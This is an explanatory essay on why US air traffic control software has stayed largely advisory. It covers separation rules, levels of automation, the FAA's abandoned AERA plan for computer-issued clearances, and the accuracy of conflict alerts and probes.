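# Why air traffic control automation has remained largely advisory

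## How air traffic control works and what advisory means

Air traffic control keeps aircraft from colliding, in the air and on runways, while keeping traffic moving. Controllers do this mostly by radio, from airport towers and from rooms of radar screens. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) both regulates aviation and runs air traffic control. The FAA handles more than 80,000 flights a day and employed 13,164 controllers at the end of fiscal year 2025, according to *Air Traffic Control Workforce* (2025), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

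Computers have helped with this work for about half a century. They draw the radar picture, predict which aircraft will come too close to each other and, in some places, suggest how to keep them apart. They mostly do not instruct aircraft themselves; a controller looks at the output, decides what to do and speaks to the pilot. Such software is advisory, meaning that its output changes nothing until a person accepts it and acts on it. With a few systems, the output takes effect, or pilots must obey it, without a controller's approval. Explanations for why only a few systems have this authority range from law and engineering to labour relations and purchasing practices, and they lead to different expectations about what will happen as the software improves.

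### One flight, gate to gate

An airliner leaving Chicago O'Hare for Washington starts with the tower, where controllers work largely by looking out of the window. They split the job into positions. *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Imperative* (National Academies, 2025) lists clearance delivery, ground control and local control among them. Clearance delivery gives the pilot the route. Ground control decides which taxiways the aircraft uses and which aircraft give way. Local control decides who uses the runway and when, so it gives the pilot permission to take off.

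Soon after takeoff, the tower passes the flight to approach control, which uses radar to manage climbs and descents around airports. In the United States, an approach control facility is called a TRACON (Terminal Radar Approach Control). A departure controller there assigns headings and altitudes that take the aircraft up through descending traffic. Chicago's TRACON is in Elgin and serves both O'Hare and Midway airports. The FAA runs 146 of these facilities, and 121 of them share a site with a tower.

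The FAA's 21 en route centres handle the cruise. Each centre divides its airspace into sectors, each run by one controller or a small team. The sector controller decides whether the flight can have the altitude the pilot wants or take a short cut, and whether it needs to turn a few degrees to pass behind another aircraft. At the edge of the sector, the controller hands the flight to the next controller, possibly in another centre. Near Washington, a second approach control, in Warrenton, Virginia, takes over, and an arrival controller fits the flight into the line of aircraft heading for the runway. The pilot then talks to the destination tower's local controller and finally to its ground controller.

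### Clearances and separation

Controllers do most of this by issuing clearances. *Section 4. ATC Clearances and Aircraft Separation*, from the FAA's manual for pilots, defines a clearance as an authorisation to proceed under specified conditions, "for the purpose of preventing collision between known aircraft". The first clearance, issued before departure, normally gives the point the aircraft is cleared to (usually the destination airport), a departure procedure, a route and an altitude. Controllers amend it with later clearances.

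To have the Washington flight climb, the centre controller says its call sign and tells it to climb and maintain "flight level three three zero", roughly 33,000 feet. The pilot repeats the number and the call sign. The controller has to listen to this readback, because the FAA's *Section 4. Radio and Interphone Communications*, part of the order that binds controllers, makes them responsible for ensuring that it is correct. In an example from AVweb's *Misheard Mistakes*, written by a controller, the controller clears an aircraft down to 4,000 feet, the pilot reads back 3,000, the controller misses the error, and the aircraft descends into another one already at 3,000.

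A pilot can refuse a controller's clearance. US regulations make the pilot in command the final authority over the operation of the aircraft, and a pilot who thinks a clearance is unsafe is supposed to ask for a different one. After accepting a clearance, though, the pilot must follow it until the controller amends it, except in an emergency.

Controllers issue clearances to maintain separation, meaning at least a set distance between aircraft, either horizontally or vertically. Two aircraft may cross directly over one another if the vertical gap is big enough. The usual minimum distances, all of which have exceptions, come from three parts of the controllers' order: FAA's *Section 5. Radar Separation*, FAA's *Section 5. Altitude Assignment and Verification* and FAA's *Section 10. Arrival Procedures and Separation*.

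| Situation | Usual minimum |
|---|---|
| En route, below 60,000 feet | 5 nautical miles |
| Near an airport, within 40 miles of the radar antenna | 3 nautical miles |
| On final approach to the same runway, last 10 miles | 2.5 nautical miles, if the airport meets certain conditions |
| Small aircraft landing behind a heavy jet | 6 nautical miles, because of the turbulence in the jet's wake |
| Vertically, up to about 41,000 feet | 1,000 feet |
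| Vertically, above that | 2,000 feet |
| Landing on a runway another aircraft is using | The other aircraft has cleared the runway, or has taken off and passed the far end |

Standard cruising altitudes separate some aircraft before a controller has to make a decision. Up to 41,000 feet, eastbound flights normally cruise at odd thousands of feet and westbound flights at even ones, so the Washington flight at 33,000 feet meets oncoming traffic at 32,000 or 34,000. Other separation depends on the controller's judgement. For example, a tower controller may clear an aircraft to land on an occupied runway after seeing that the required gap will exist by the time the aircraft crosses the threshold.

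Two airliners flying head-on, each at 450 knots, approach each other at fifteen miles a minute, so they would close a five-mile minimum separation in twenty seconds. A controller who waited until they reached that minimum to act would be much too late. Most of the skill lies in prediction, which computers also began doing early.

The kind of decision a prediction supports depends largely on how far ahead it reaches. Traffic flow management works many minutes to hours ahead and matches the number of flights to what the airspace and airports can handle. If a facility has too few qualified controllers for the expected peak, the FAA delays departures and arrivals, as the National Academies describe. The FAA also keeps predefined alternative routes for bad weather or congestion. These have codes, such as PITORDN1 for one route from Pittsburgh to Chicago, so a controller can reroute a departing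 flight by reading out eight characters. A poor decision at this range wastes time and fuel, but somebody can usually correct it later.

Controllers usually act minutes ahead, changing the heading, altitude or speed of a flight when they see that it will come too close to another. For cases where this fails and only seconds remain, airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft independently of the ground and can instruct the pilots to climb or descend. A pilot who departs from a clearance to follow such an instruction tells the controller afterwards, "as soon as possible" in the FAA manual's wording. An automated system can therefore already override a controller's clearance, but only in the last seconds before a possible collision, when there is no time to ask anyone.

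### The ten levels and the four stages

"Automated" is an imprecise word for all this. The usual way to make it more precise is a ten-level scale by the engineer Thomas Sheridan. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), the first of two studies by an expert panel for the FAA, reproduces the scale, which is paraphrased below.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person decides and acts |
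| 2 | Offers the full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a limited time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

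A single number leaves out a lot, because a system can automate one part of a job completely and the rest not at all. The panel's second study, the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), therefore kept the ten levels for choosing an action and added separate scales for handling information and for carrying the action out. Splitting information handling in two gives four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

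A radar display automates the first stage almost entirely, so controllers no longer plot positions by hand. It is at level 1 on the ten-level scale, which concerns the choice of action, because it doesn't propose any action. A conflict alert also automates the second stage. The computer projects the tracks of two aircraft forward, compares them, and warns the controller if they are about to lose separation, usually within a couple of minutes. However well it works, the alert is still at level 1 for the third stage, because it leaves the remedy to the controller.

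A suggested heading is level 4. The controller can carry it out by speaking to the pilot or by pressing a key to have the computer send it over a data link, a text channel to the cockpit. In the 1998 study, the keystroke counts as an automatic way of carrying out a level 4 suggestion, but on Sheridan's original scale it looks exactly like level 5. The difference matters little, because either way nothing goes to the aircraft until a person approves it.

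A system that sends a clearance by itself is at level 6 if it gives the controller a few seconds to stop the clearance, and at level 7 if it only tells the controller after sending it. The border between an advisory system and a system with authority therefore runs between levels 5 and 6, where the result of the controller doing nothing changes. If the controller is busy with a problem on the other side of the screen and doesn't respond, a level 5 system holds the clearance, as if the controller had refused it, while a level 6 system sends it, as if the controller had consented.

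The 1998 National Research Council panel also saw a difference in risk. The consequences of automatically handing a flight to the next controller are easy to predict, but they are harder to predict when automation sends a clearance to an aircraft, because the pilot may be unable to comply or may follow it incorrectly. For riskier tasks, the panel wanted automation only to suggest actions.

### Authority and capability

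"Advisory" means that a person may refuse the software's output, regardless of how good the software is. The National Research Council drew the distinction in 1997 with an example from the cockpit. The Airbus A320 has software that keeps the aircraft inside safe limits of flight, and pilots cannot override it without switching off some of the flight control computers. The Boeing 777 and the MD-11 had similar protections, but with soft limits that the crew could override. The two designs differ in whether the pilot or the computer has final authority, and a manufacturer could change that without making the computer more capable.

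A system's name is a poor guide to whether it is advisory. Pilots are expected to obey a TCAS instruction to climb or descend, even though it is officially called a "resolution advisory" and in many aircraft they carry it out by hand, as they would a level 4 suggestion. It belongs with the systems that have authority, because the test is who may refuse.

Advisory software can still affect what controllers are permitted to do. Some American towers have software, known as safety logic, that monitors the runways and warns of likely collisions. Controllers at towers without it may not clear an aircraft to land on a runway where another is waiting in position to take off. Controllers at towers running it in its full configuration may do so unless the cloud is below 800 feet or the visibility is under two miles, according to the FAA order. Controllers still issue the landing clearances, but safety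 already depends partly on the software.

### A check or a lag

The long survival of human authority over separation has two possible explanations. One is that it is a durable check. On this view, better software does not replace having someone outside the computer who can notice that it has gone wrong, and someone who answers for the result. The National Research Council made the first of these points in 1997, when it judged automation far from able to detect its own failures and doubted that any designer could foresee every situation. If this explanation is right, human authority should survive much better technology, as well as strong pressures such as growing traffic or a shortage of controllers.

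On the other reading, the advisory role is a lag. Controllers keep authority because specific obstacles prevent its transfer to the machine. Perhaps nobody can yet prove the software safe enough, or the law assigns the duty to a person, or a union objects, or the agency cannot finish a large computer project. If the obstacle were removed, authority should pass to the machine within a reasonable number of years. Places with fewer obstacles should also make the change first.

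The length of the delay doesn't show which reading is right, because either a durable check or a very stubborn obstacle would produce decades of advisory software. The useful evidence comes from cases where one obstacle has gone and the others remain, and from how the few systems that did get authority differed from the rest. A third outcome would fit neither reading well. Controllers might keep the right to refuse the software's advice but stop using it because there is more traffic on the screen than anyone can think through. The system would still be formally advisory, but the controllers' right to refuse would be a very weak check.

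The same question comes up in the debate on AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI spreads slowly through safety-critical work because complex models are hard to test against everything they will meet in use and because regulation is strict. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in internal validation but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. They also argue that people can let AI grow more capable while withholding power, meaning the ability to change its environment. Air traffic control fits both claims rather well. It fits less well with their view that requiring a human to approve every machine decision mostly leads to rubber-stamping or to losing to a less safe competitor, since controllers have worked in roughly that way for decades. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*,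 oliviahelens accepts that adoption is slow in safety-critical fields but objects that *AI as Normal Technology* uses such points to understate AI's impact. Air traffic control is weak evidence on that objection, because it is a heavily regulated public service and doesn't show how fast AI spreads where nobody has to approve it.

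## The 1981 plan to let computers issue clearances

In 1981 the FAA proposed to give computers much of the authority over separation that controllers still hold. The programme was called AERA, originally short for Automated En Route Air Traffic Control. In its final phase, computers at the en route centres would find conflicts, choose the resolutions and send the clearances to aircraft without a controller's approval. The FAA never built that phase. In 1994 it abandoned most of the Advanced Automation System, the computer system AERA was supposed to run on. By then, even the first phase, which was purely advisory, was not in service.

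### Why the FAA wanted it

The idea was older than the programme. In 1973 the centres completed their move to NAS Stage A, a computer system that matched radar tracks with flight plans, so the same machines held both an aircraft's position and its intended route. Gary Nelson worked on the programme at MITRE, the non-profit organisation that did much of the FAA's systems engineering. In his memoir of those years, *AERA 3 and the NAS Plan* (2024), he recalls a colleague showing him a 1973 report that anticipated AERA's final phase. Mertes and Jenney's *Automation Applications in an Advanced Air Traffic Management System* (1974) set out a method for dividing control tasks between people and machines, and recommended divisions for five levels of automation.

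The FAA's *The AERA Concept*, dated 24 March 1981, set out the full plan. In *Back To The Future*, an article for the international controllers' federation, Domogala writes that the project started after that year's controllers' strike. But the strike came in August, so it can't have been the original motive.

The team's main complaint was that controllers often had to keep aircraft out of empty airspace. Pilots flying jets from LaGuardia to Washington wanted to cruise at 24,000 to 26,000 feet, but until shortly before 1981 the rules held them to about 16,000. The limit kept them below departures from Kennedy that might be climbing across their path, and it kept them out of the sectors above, which limited the workload of the controllers there. It also made a Boeing 727 burn 7 to 8 percent more fuel. The FAA had since raised the limit to 20,000 feet, which cut the extra fuel use by at least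 half. Without any restriction, the two streams of traffic would have conflicted only about one percent of the time, or three percent at busy periods, but controllers restricted every flight because they didn't have time to check each one individually.

With a computer able to check every flight, the FAA team expected fuel savings of 3 percent nationally, or $250 million a year. It also expected AERA to at least double controllers' productivity, which it valued at $300 million a year after allowing for traffic growth. Together the two benefits had a present value of about $6 billion. The team also expected fewer mistakes. Controllers' errors were breaching separation standards about one and a half times a day, and more than half of the recorded causes were failures of coordination, attention, communication or judgement.

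### From trajectory to clearance

In AERA's design, the computer starts predicting each aircraft's path about thirty minutes before the aircraft enters the centre's airspace. It uses the flight plan, the winds and the known performance of that type of aircraft to calculate a series of points, each with a horizontal position, an altitude and a time. As the flight proceeds, the computer compares the radar track with this prediction. It adjusts the times if the aircraft is early or late, and raises an alert if the aircraft strays too far sideways or vertically.

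Next the computer looks for conflicts, projecting flights 10 to 30 minutes ahead. A coarse filter removes pairs of aircraft whose paths never come close, or which pass the same place at very different times. For each remaining pair, the computer estimates the smallest horizontal distance likely between the two aircraft. It counts the pair as a conflict if that distance is below a set threshold and the aircraft will also be too close vertically, normally within 1,000 feet, during the same stretch of flight.

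The computer declares a conflict when it predicts that two aircraft will pass within a distance S, which varies with the time left before their closest approach. When that time is less than about ten minutes, S equals the official separation minimum plus a margin for prediction error, so the computer almost never misses a conflict. Further ahead, the predictions are worse, and a large S would produce many false conflicts and pointless replanning. The computer therefore sets S to keep false alarms below a chosen rate. Far enough ahead, S falls to zero and the computer declares no conflicts. The FAA team expected it to predict conflicts reliably up to twenty minutes ahead, and to identify every potential conflict at least five minutes before the closest approach.

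To resolve a conflict, the computer selects which aircraft should give way and tries possible manoeuvres in order of preference until one works. It might turn the LaGuardia flight behind the Kennedy departure, or hold it at a lower altitude until the two have crossed. It then checks the new trajectory for conflicts with all other aircraft. If it finds none, it stores the manoeuvre as an instruction attached to a point on the route.

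When the aircraft reaches that point, the computer checks the situation again. If the conflict has disappeared, it sends nothing. Otherwise it sends the first clearance, perhaps a shallow left turn, and later a second one to put the aircraft back on course.

The computer would send each clearance over a data link, and the pilot would accept it the same way. For aircraft without a data link, the team proposed a synthetic voice on the ordinary radio frequency. The pilot could reply with a $25 to $30 tone keypad or with the identification button on the aircraft's transponder, the device that answers the ground radar. The button could confirm only that a message had arrived, so the voice would read each clearance twice and the pilot would press the button if the two versions matched. This is a weaker check than a spoken readback because nobody on the ground would hear what altitude the pilot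 had understood.

### The controller as manager

According to the FAA document, the controller "is not in the loop in AERA with respect to aircraft control" and does not have to monitor the clearances. Each controller or pair of controllers would manage a sector several times the usual size and intervene only in exceptional cases. They would negotiate with pilots who disliked a clearance, help aircraft around storms, and handle emergencies and unusual flights such as aerial refuelling. They could take over control of any aircraft, or tell the computer to resolve a conflict with a turn instead of a change of altitude and let it work out the heading.

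Controllers would not have to make urgent decisions about separation. If normal planning failed and a separate monitoring function found two aircraft getting too close, the computer would show the controller its proposed solution and send it unless the controller intervened. The plan called for level 6 automation on Sheridan's scale in the situation where a mistake would do the most harm.

The team itself raised the obvious objection that people may not monitor a process well if they are hardly involved in it. It thought this "should not be a major problem", because controllers would still review traffic flows and resolve the occasional conflict. But a controller who spends the morning rerouting flights around a thunderstorm doesn't learn from that what the computer is doing with the rest of the traffic. A better defence of the design is that it relied very little on controllers noticing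 anything in time.

The team aimed for less than one complete outage per centre in twenty years, lasting no more than an hour. It assumed that controllers could not sort out the traffic quickly enough during one, so AERA would keep preparing a backup clearance for every aircraft and store it outside the centre, at radio and radar sites or neighbouring facilities. These clearances would go out automatically if the centre went down. Some aircraft would continue into working airspace next door, some would circle where they were, and others would fly to a clear spot and hold. A preliminary analysis suggested that about half of the traffic could continue, and that no more than 5 to 12 percent would need to fly far to a holding area. Controllers would then guide the holding aircraft out by hand. Traffic would have to stay light until AERA recovered, partly because the centre would have only enough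 staff to operate with AERA working.

The FAA team also proposed an interim version for some sectors. It would predict conflicts, resolve them and compose the clearances, but the controller "would still have final authority to issue clearances". This advisory version was much easier to build because it needed neither automatic transmission of clearances nor full protection against failure. If the computer stopped, the controller would already be following the traffic, having issued every clearance.

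### Six packages, with authority last

By 1983 the FAA had divided AERA into six packages. *Operational and Functional Description of the AERA Packages* (Lipps and Swedish, 1983) describes what each would add.

| Package | What the computer adds | How a clearance goes out |
|---|---|---|
| AERA 1.01 | Predicts trajectories, conflicts and sector workload | The controller composes and issues it |
| AERA 1.02 | Checks metering advice for conflicts and reminds the controller of planned altitude changes | The controller issues it |
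| AERA 2.01 | Suggests a type of manoeuvre | The controller fills in the details and issues it |
| AERA 2.02 | Offers several complete resolutions | The controller picks one and approves the data link message |
| AERA 2.03 | Offers one resolution, chosen with later conflicts and metering in mind | The computer sends it after a set time unless the controller stops it |
| AERA 3 | Chooses the resolution itself | The computer sends it and can inform the controller |

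In AERA 2.03, the computer would only advise on some decisions but have authority over others. A controller would still have to approve a conflict resolution before the computer put it into the plan. But from AERA 2.02 onwards the computer could put metering manoeuvres into the plan without approval, so in AERA 2.03 an aircraft could receive a clearance that nobody had approved.

The later plan also changed who was responsible. Under the 1981 plan, the controller was responsible for routine separation only if AERA or a pilot raised the alarm. In AERA 3, as Lipps and Swedish describe it, the controller "no longer plays an active role" in carrying out the plan but remains responsible for the actions taken. They conclude that the controller must therefore be able to follow what the computer is doing. They admit that it is unclear how much detail this would take, which I find the weakest point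 in the scheme.

The 1981 plan leaves a person responsible for decisions made by a machine, with no settled way for that person to keep up with the machine. Lipps and Swedish call full automation the goal but write that the FAA might never completely achieve it.

Lipps and Swedish expected AERA 1 to give airlines and other airspace users most of their benefits, because better conflict prediction was enough to allow more direct routes. AERA 2 would mainly raise controllers' productivity. Airlines could therefore get most of what they wanted without controllers giving up any authority.

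### The Advanced Automation System

AERA needed new computers, and these were part of a much larger project. The National Airspace System Plan, which the FAA issued in December 1981, called for modernising nearly everything it used to control traffic. At its centre was the Advanced Automation System. Zellweger (1983), in *Advanced Automation System (AAS) Transition Strategy*, lays out four steps:

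1. Put the existing software on faster "Host" computers.
2. Give controllers new workstations, with electronic flight data instead of printed paper strips.
3. Replace the central software, adding AERA 1.
4. Move the approach controls into the en route centres, leaving 23 large facilities and about 300 towers.

The FAA promised the full system for the early to mid 1990s. Under the 1985 edition of the plan, which Nelson quotes, the first of the new computers would start work in late 1992 and AERA 1 in 1993, and AERA 2 and 3 would follow by 2000.

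The Host computers arrived by 1989, but little else arrived close to the promised schedule. The FAA later replaced the en route and approach control systems through separate programmes, which were still under way when Nelson retired from the agency in 2011. The only AERA function he knew to be in use by then was a version of the conflict probe.

### Benefits for airlines, costs for the FAA

Nelson worked on MITRE's cost-benefit analysis of the Advanced Automation System in 1984 and 1985 and again from 1987 to 1989. The 1985 plan had promised to "reduce FAA costs to the taxpayer", but the analysts found that it would not.

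Nelson recalls that the plan's effect on staffing and maintenance costs was neutral at best, before counting the large cost of buying the system. The new controller positions had more equipment that could go wrong. An existing position had one main screen, a small auxiliary display, a printer and a board for paper strips, while the new one had three larger displays and its own processors. Merging facilities didn't help much either. It might reduce the number of controllers, but those who remained would earn more because their pay depended on how much traffic their facility handled. The benefits to airspace users, however, comfortably exceeded all the costs.

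The FAA's budget also understated the purchase price. In the second round, the analysts made their own estimate, which allowed for the risk of overruns and was substantially higher. Nelson remembers reading around 1994 that the cost had reached about $3 billion, very close to what they had predicted seven years earlier.

Nelson's memoir needs some care here because he wrote it thirty years later, without the exact results, and at one point wrongly treats the Congressional Budget Office as an earlier name for GAO. GAO's auditors reported a far bigger overrun. The estimated development cost tripled from $2.5 billion to $7.6 billion, with delays of eight years or more for a system that would do less than promised. The FAA's administrator, David Hinson, dropped or cut back the programme's main parts in June 1994. Nelson instead writes that Congress, which was certainly unhappy with the programme,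 cancelled it. The audits support Nelson on the overrun and the delay. His claim that the benefits still justified the cost rests on an analysis he helped to write, and a tripled cost would make that claim harder to defend.

### What the failure says about authority

Nelson mostly blames management. He thinks the overruns were normal for a project of this kind, and that the FAA and Congress should have expected them. He also thinks that dividing the work among contractors kept MITRE's engineers too far from the design. Many of his colleagues instead criticized the FAA for trying to change everything in one "big bang". He rejects this, and Zellweger's strategy partly supports him, since it had separate steps at least two years apart to let each one settle. But the existing software ran to about a million lines and the FAA could not replace it function by function, so the third step still required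 a very large change all at once.

Nelson also points to budget rules. Congress looked at what the system would save the FAA, but most of the gains would have gone to airlines and passengers. This probably made the programme easier to cancel, but it can't fully explain the cancellation, because Nelson doubts that NAS Stage A saved the government money either, and the FAA finished that system.

Neither explanation, poor management or a narrow view of the budget, has much to do with whether a computer should issue clearances. The same problems ended AERA 1, which was purely advisory, along with the rest.

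The evidence that the technology was immature is mixed. The 1981 team thought the hardware was already good enough, and the programme ran into trouble with software for workstations and basic data processing long before anyone had to trust automatic clearances. AERA 3 was much less mature. Around 1990 about 150 people were working on AERA at MITRE, many of them on specifications and prototypes, but Nelson never got a simulation of his own proposals for the final phase. One proposal built on the work of his colleague Bill Niedringhaus, who had expressed the limits on an aircraft's path as linear constraints so that a standard optimisation method could find the best permitted route. The method also gives each constraint a "shadow price", the gain from loosening it slightly. Nelson wanted to use these prices to coordinate the computers separating individual aircraft with those managing the overall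 flow of traffic. He only outlined the idea, and he concedes that AERA 3 would have been "ahead of its time", suitable for research but not for operation.

The remaining explanation, that the human role was never resolved, is the one that directly concerns authority. MITRE worked on this problem with a team of controllers for each phase of AERA. Nelson thinks MITRE had some success in persuading the AERA 3 team that people should supervise the automation, much as operators supervise a power grid, rather than make rapid tactical decisions. This is the recollection of someone who was arguing for the idea, and agreement in a meeting doesn't show that controllers could run a sector that way. The programme ended before anyone could test whether they could supervise AERA 3 in live traffic or take over when it failed.

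The AERA programme ended before it reached the phase in which the human role would have mattered, so that role was not what stopped it. The FAA wanted to hand over authority but could not finish the computers, which on its own fits the view that humans keep authority only until the technology is ready. Later events fit that view less well. The FAA eventually replaced its en route computers and adopted the conflict probe, but it did not return to automatic clearances, so missing computers were at most one of the obstacles. Nelson tried to revive part of the AERA 3 concept with the FAA's traffic flow office between about 2002 and 2004, without success.

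## Conflict alerts and conflict probes

The conflict probe, which continued after AERA ended, joined an older and simpler tool in American control rooms, the conflict alert. The alert uses only the aircraft's current motion, while the probe also uses their flight plans and predicts conflicts up to twenty minutes ahead. Neither proposes resolutions, as the experimental software does.

### How the two tools predict

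For a conflict alert, the designers choose a distance that counts as unsafe and a look-ahead time long enough for a controller and a pilot to react. The program then projects each aircraft forward from its radar track, assuming it keeps its present speed and direction. If the gap between two projected positions falls below the unsafe distance within the look-ahead time, the alert goes off. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) sets out these steps for the FAA. The real programs are much more complicated, because they also have to handle noisy radar data and aircraft that are already turning.

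En route, the alert looks two to three minutes ahead. One reason it looks further ahead there than around airports, according to AVweb's *Inside Conflict Alert*, is that a centre's computer could take half a minute or more to check every pair of aircraft. Around airports, aircraft routinely fly close together and turn sharply, so the distances that count as unsafe have to be small. Tang's NASA study, *Tactical Separation and Safety Alerting System for Terminal Airspace*, gives them as 1.2 nautical miles and 375 feet in most of the airspace, and half a mile and 275 feet near a runway. The usual minimum separation is 3 miles or 1,000 feet, so two aircraft may already have lost separation when this alert sounds.

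A conflict probe predicts and compares whole flight paths, much as AERA was designed to do. Controllers can also use it for trial planning, in which they enter a change of route or altitude and check it for conflicts before giving the clearance.

### Two aircraft on crossing routes

Suppose aircraft A is flying east and aircraft B north, at the same altitude and both at 480 knots, or 8 nautical miles a minute. Their routes cross at a right angle. A is 80 miles from the crossing and B is 88 miles from it, so A will get there in ten minutes and B in eleven. After t minutes, the distance between them follows from Pythagoras:

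distance² = (8t − 80)² + (8t − 88)²

This is smallest at t = 10.5, when A is 4 miles past the crossing and B is 4 miles short of it. They are then √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 miles, apart. The en route minimum is 5 miles, so there is no conflict. (For tracks at any angle, the closest approach comes at t = −(r·v)/(v·v), where r is A's position relative to B and v is A's velocity relative to B.)

Suppose the wind forecast is slightly wrong, so the program takes A's ground speed to be 470 knots instead of 480. The error in the prediction depends on how early the program makes it.

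| Time until A reaches the crossing | Predicted closest approach | True closest approach |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 5.4 miles | 5.7 miles |
| 10 minutes | 4.4 miles | 5.7 miles |
| 20 minutes | 3.2 miles | 5.7 miles |

The error makes no practical difference at two minutes, but at ten minutes it causes the program to report a conflict that will not happen. If the error were reversed, with A flying at 470 knots and the program using 480, the program would miss a real conflict.

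An unknown turn causes a larger prediction error. If A turns 20 degrees right, towards B's route, 24 miles before the crossing, the two aircraft pass 1.3 miles apart. If it turns 20 degrees left instead, they pass about 12 miles apart. A program that only extends radar tracks predicts 5.7 miles in both cases until A starts turning, which is about three minutes before the closest approach for the right turn and about four for the left.

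A probe predicts this correctly if the turn is in the flight plan. But if the controller has just told A by radio to skip the turn and hasn't typed the change into the computer, the probe will predict a near-collision between two aircraft that are going to pass at a legal distance.

Bilimoria, Paglione and Lee, in *Performance Analysis of a Conflict Probe Utilizing Only State Vector Information*, measured these effects with nearly eight hours of traffic above 18,000 feet at the Indianapolis centre. Real traffic contains few conflicts because controllers remove them, so the researchers shifted the flights in time until 546 pairs lost separation. They then ran a program that predicted conflicts only by extending radar tracks. The rates of missed conflicts and false alerts both rose steeply as the look-ahead grew to five minutes, then more slowly towards 100 percent. More than half of the close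 pairs had changed route or altitude shortly beforehand. The program's lack of flight plans accounted for much of the error at short look-ahead times, but mattered less at longer ones because small errors in the radar tracks had grown so large.

### Missed conflicts against false alerts

Designers can catch more conflicts by adding a margin. With a two-mile margin, the program would flag every pair predicted to pass within seven miles, which would cover a ten-knot wind error in the example at ten minutes. It would also flag A and B when the data were correct and there was no conflict. Allendoerfer and colleagues explain that a longer look-ahead involves a similar choice, since fewer alerts come too late to help but more go off for aircraft that were about to turn away anyway. Because a missed conflict can kill people and a false alert takes up some attention, designers set safety alerts to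 go off on fairly weak evidence.

Conflicts are also rare compared with harmless encounters, so even a low error rate produces mostly false alarms. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, reanalysed FAA tests of the current American probe on about 17,000 encounters at the Washington centre. They defined an encounter as two aircraft coming within 25 miles and 4,000 feet of each other. With its existing settings, the probe flagged about 92 percent of conflicts in time and wrongly flagged about 8 percent of harmless encounters, which meant nine false alarms for every correct one. The best experimental settings cut the ratio to four to one. These tests also used time-shifted flights, so a controller at work wouldn't see exactly these ratios.

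Controllers can tolerate a ratio like this because they can dismiss many false alarms at a glance, and because they often have information the computer lacks, such as a turn agreed by radio. A system with the authority to act on the same predictions would move nine pairs of aircraft unnecessarily for every pair that needed it, and any of those moves could create a new conflict. It could wait until the prediction was firmer, as was planned for AERA, but it would lose some of the benefit of predicting conflicts so far ahead.

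Missing information is a good reason to keep today's probe advisory, but a weaker reason to keep every future system advisory. Some of the information is missing because controllers give clearances by voice and don't always enter them into the computer. A computer that sent the clearances itself would have a record of all of them, but it would still have to deal with inaccurate wind data and with pilots who don't follow the clearances they accepted.

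### The probe in service

The American probe began as the User Request Evaluation Tool, or URET, which MITRE developed and Lockheed Martin built. Field trials started in 1996. According to MITRE, the prototype at first checked for conflicts only when a controller asked, but soon did so continuously, and the Indianapolis and Memphis centres came to use it every day. The aviation news outlet AIN (2006) reported that URET was running at 20 en route centres by December 2006. The function is now part of En Route Automation Modernization (ERAM), the system that replaced the centres' Host computers.

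FAA's *Chapter 13. Decision Support Tools*, an older part of the controllers' order, required controllers to scan URET for predicted conflicts, evaluate each one and act early. The layout of the workstation made this less likely in practice. A busy sector has a radar controller, who talks to the pilots, and a second controller, who helps with planning. Rein and colleagues wrote in 2012 that the probe's warnings appeared only on the second controller's planning screen, as a red number for a predicted loss of separation or a yellow one for a less certain conflict. The radar controller got no notification. A controller working alone, especially in heavy traffic, would probably look at the planning screen little, if at all.

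The FAA was considering whether to show the warnings on the radar screen too, but controllers generally thought there were too many false or useless ones. Rein and colleagues tried to establish how accurate the probe would have to be by pooling twelve experiments on people working with imperfect automation. Performance improved once the automation was right about 65 percent of the time, although the uncertainty ran from 39 to 72 percent and only one experiment concerned air traffic control. The probe scored about 92 percent if correctly giving no warning about harmless encounters was counted, and about 10 percent if it wasn't. Its accuracy was therefore well above or well below the threshold, depending on whether giving no warning about two aircraft 24 miles apart counts as a correct result.

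The probe was even more advisory than its place on the ten-level scale suggests, because the controller who could act on a warning often didn't have it in view.

### How often alerts are wrong in the field

The conflict alert does appear in front of the radar controller, and researchers have studied it much more closely. Their figures vary partly because they count different things. In most of these studies, a false alert is one where the aircraft would have stayed far enough apart even if nobody had acted. A nuisance alert is one that tells the controller nothing useful. If a controller has already told a pilot to turn and the alert goes off before the aircraft responds, the alert is true but still a nuisance. (Allendoerfer and colleagues use "false" more narrowly, for alerts involving a radar target that doesn't exist.)

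Allendoerfer and colleagues matched 607 conflict alerts from 5 en route centres and 17 airport-area facilities with recordings of what controllers said around each alert. Controllers made no relevant call in 62 percent of en route cases and 44 percent of airport-area cases. When they did respond, they had started before the alert 67 percent of the time. A wider sample of 1,573 alerts included no recorded case of a controller's error leading to a loss of separation.

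*Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) called 62 percent of en route alerts "unnecessary", the same percentage that got no response. The same team's 2007 report had estimated that 81 to 87 percent of all conflict alerts were nuisances. The higher figure makes sense if it includes alerts that arrived after the controller had acted. Neither figure directly measures usefulness, because a controller who doesn't respond may have looked at the alert and decided to wait, or may not have noticed it. Over half of the aircraft in the en route alerts were on special flights, such as military training, where close flying can be agreed in advance.

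Controllers who get many useless alerts could learn to ignore the useful ones. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, looked for this "cry-wolf" effect in radar tracks from around 497 alerts at five facilities. For each alert, they checked whether it was true, whether an aircraft then changed course or altitude, how long that took and whether separation was lost. They classed 47 percent of the alerts as false. But controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to leave them unanswered. They had often responded before the alert.

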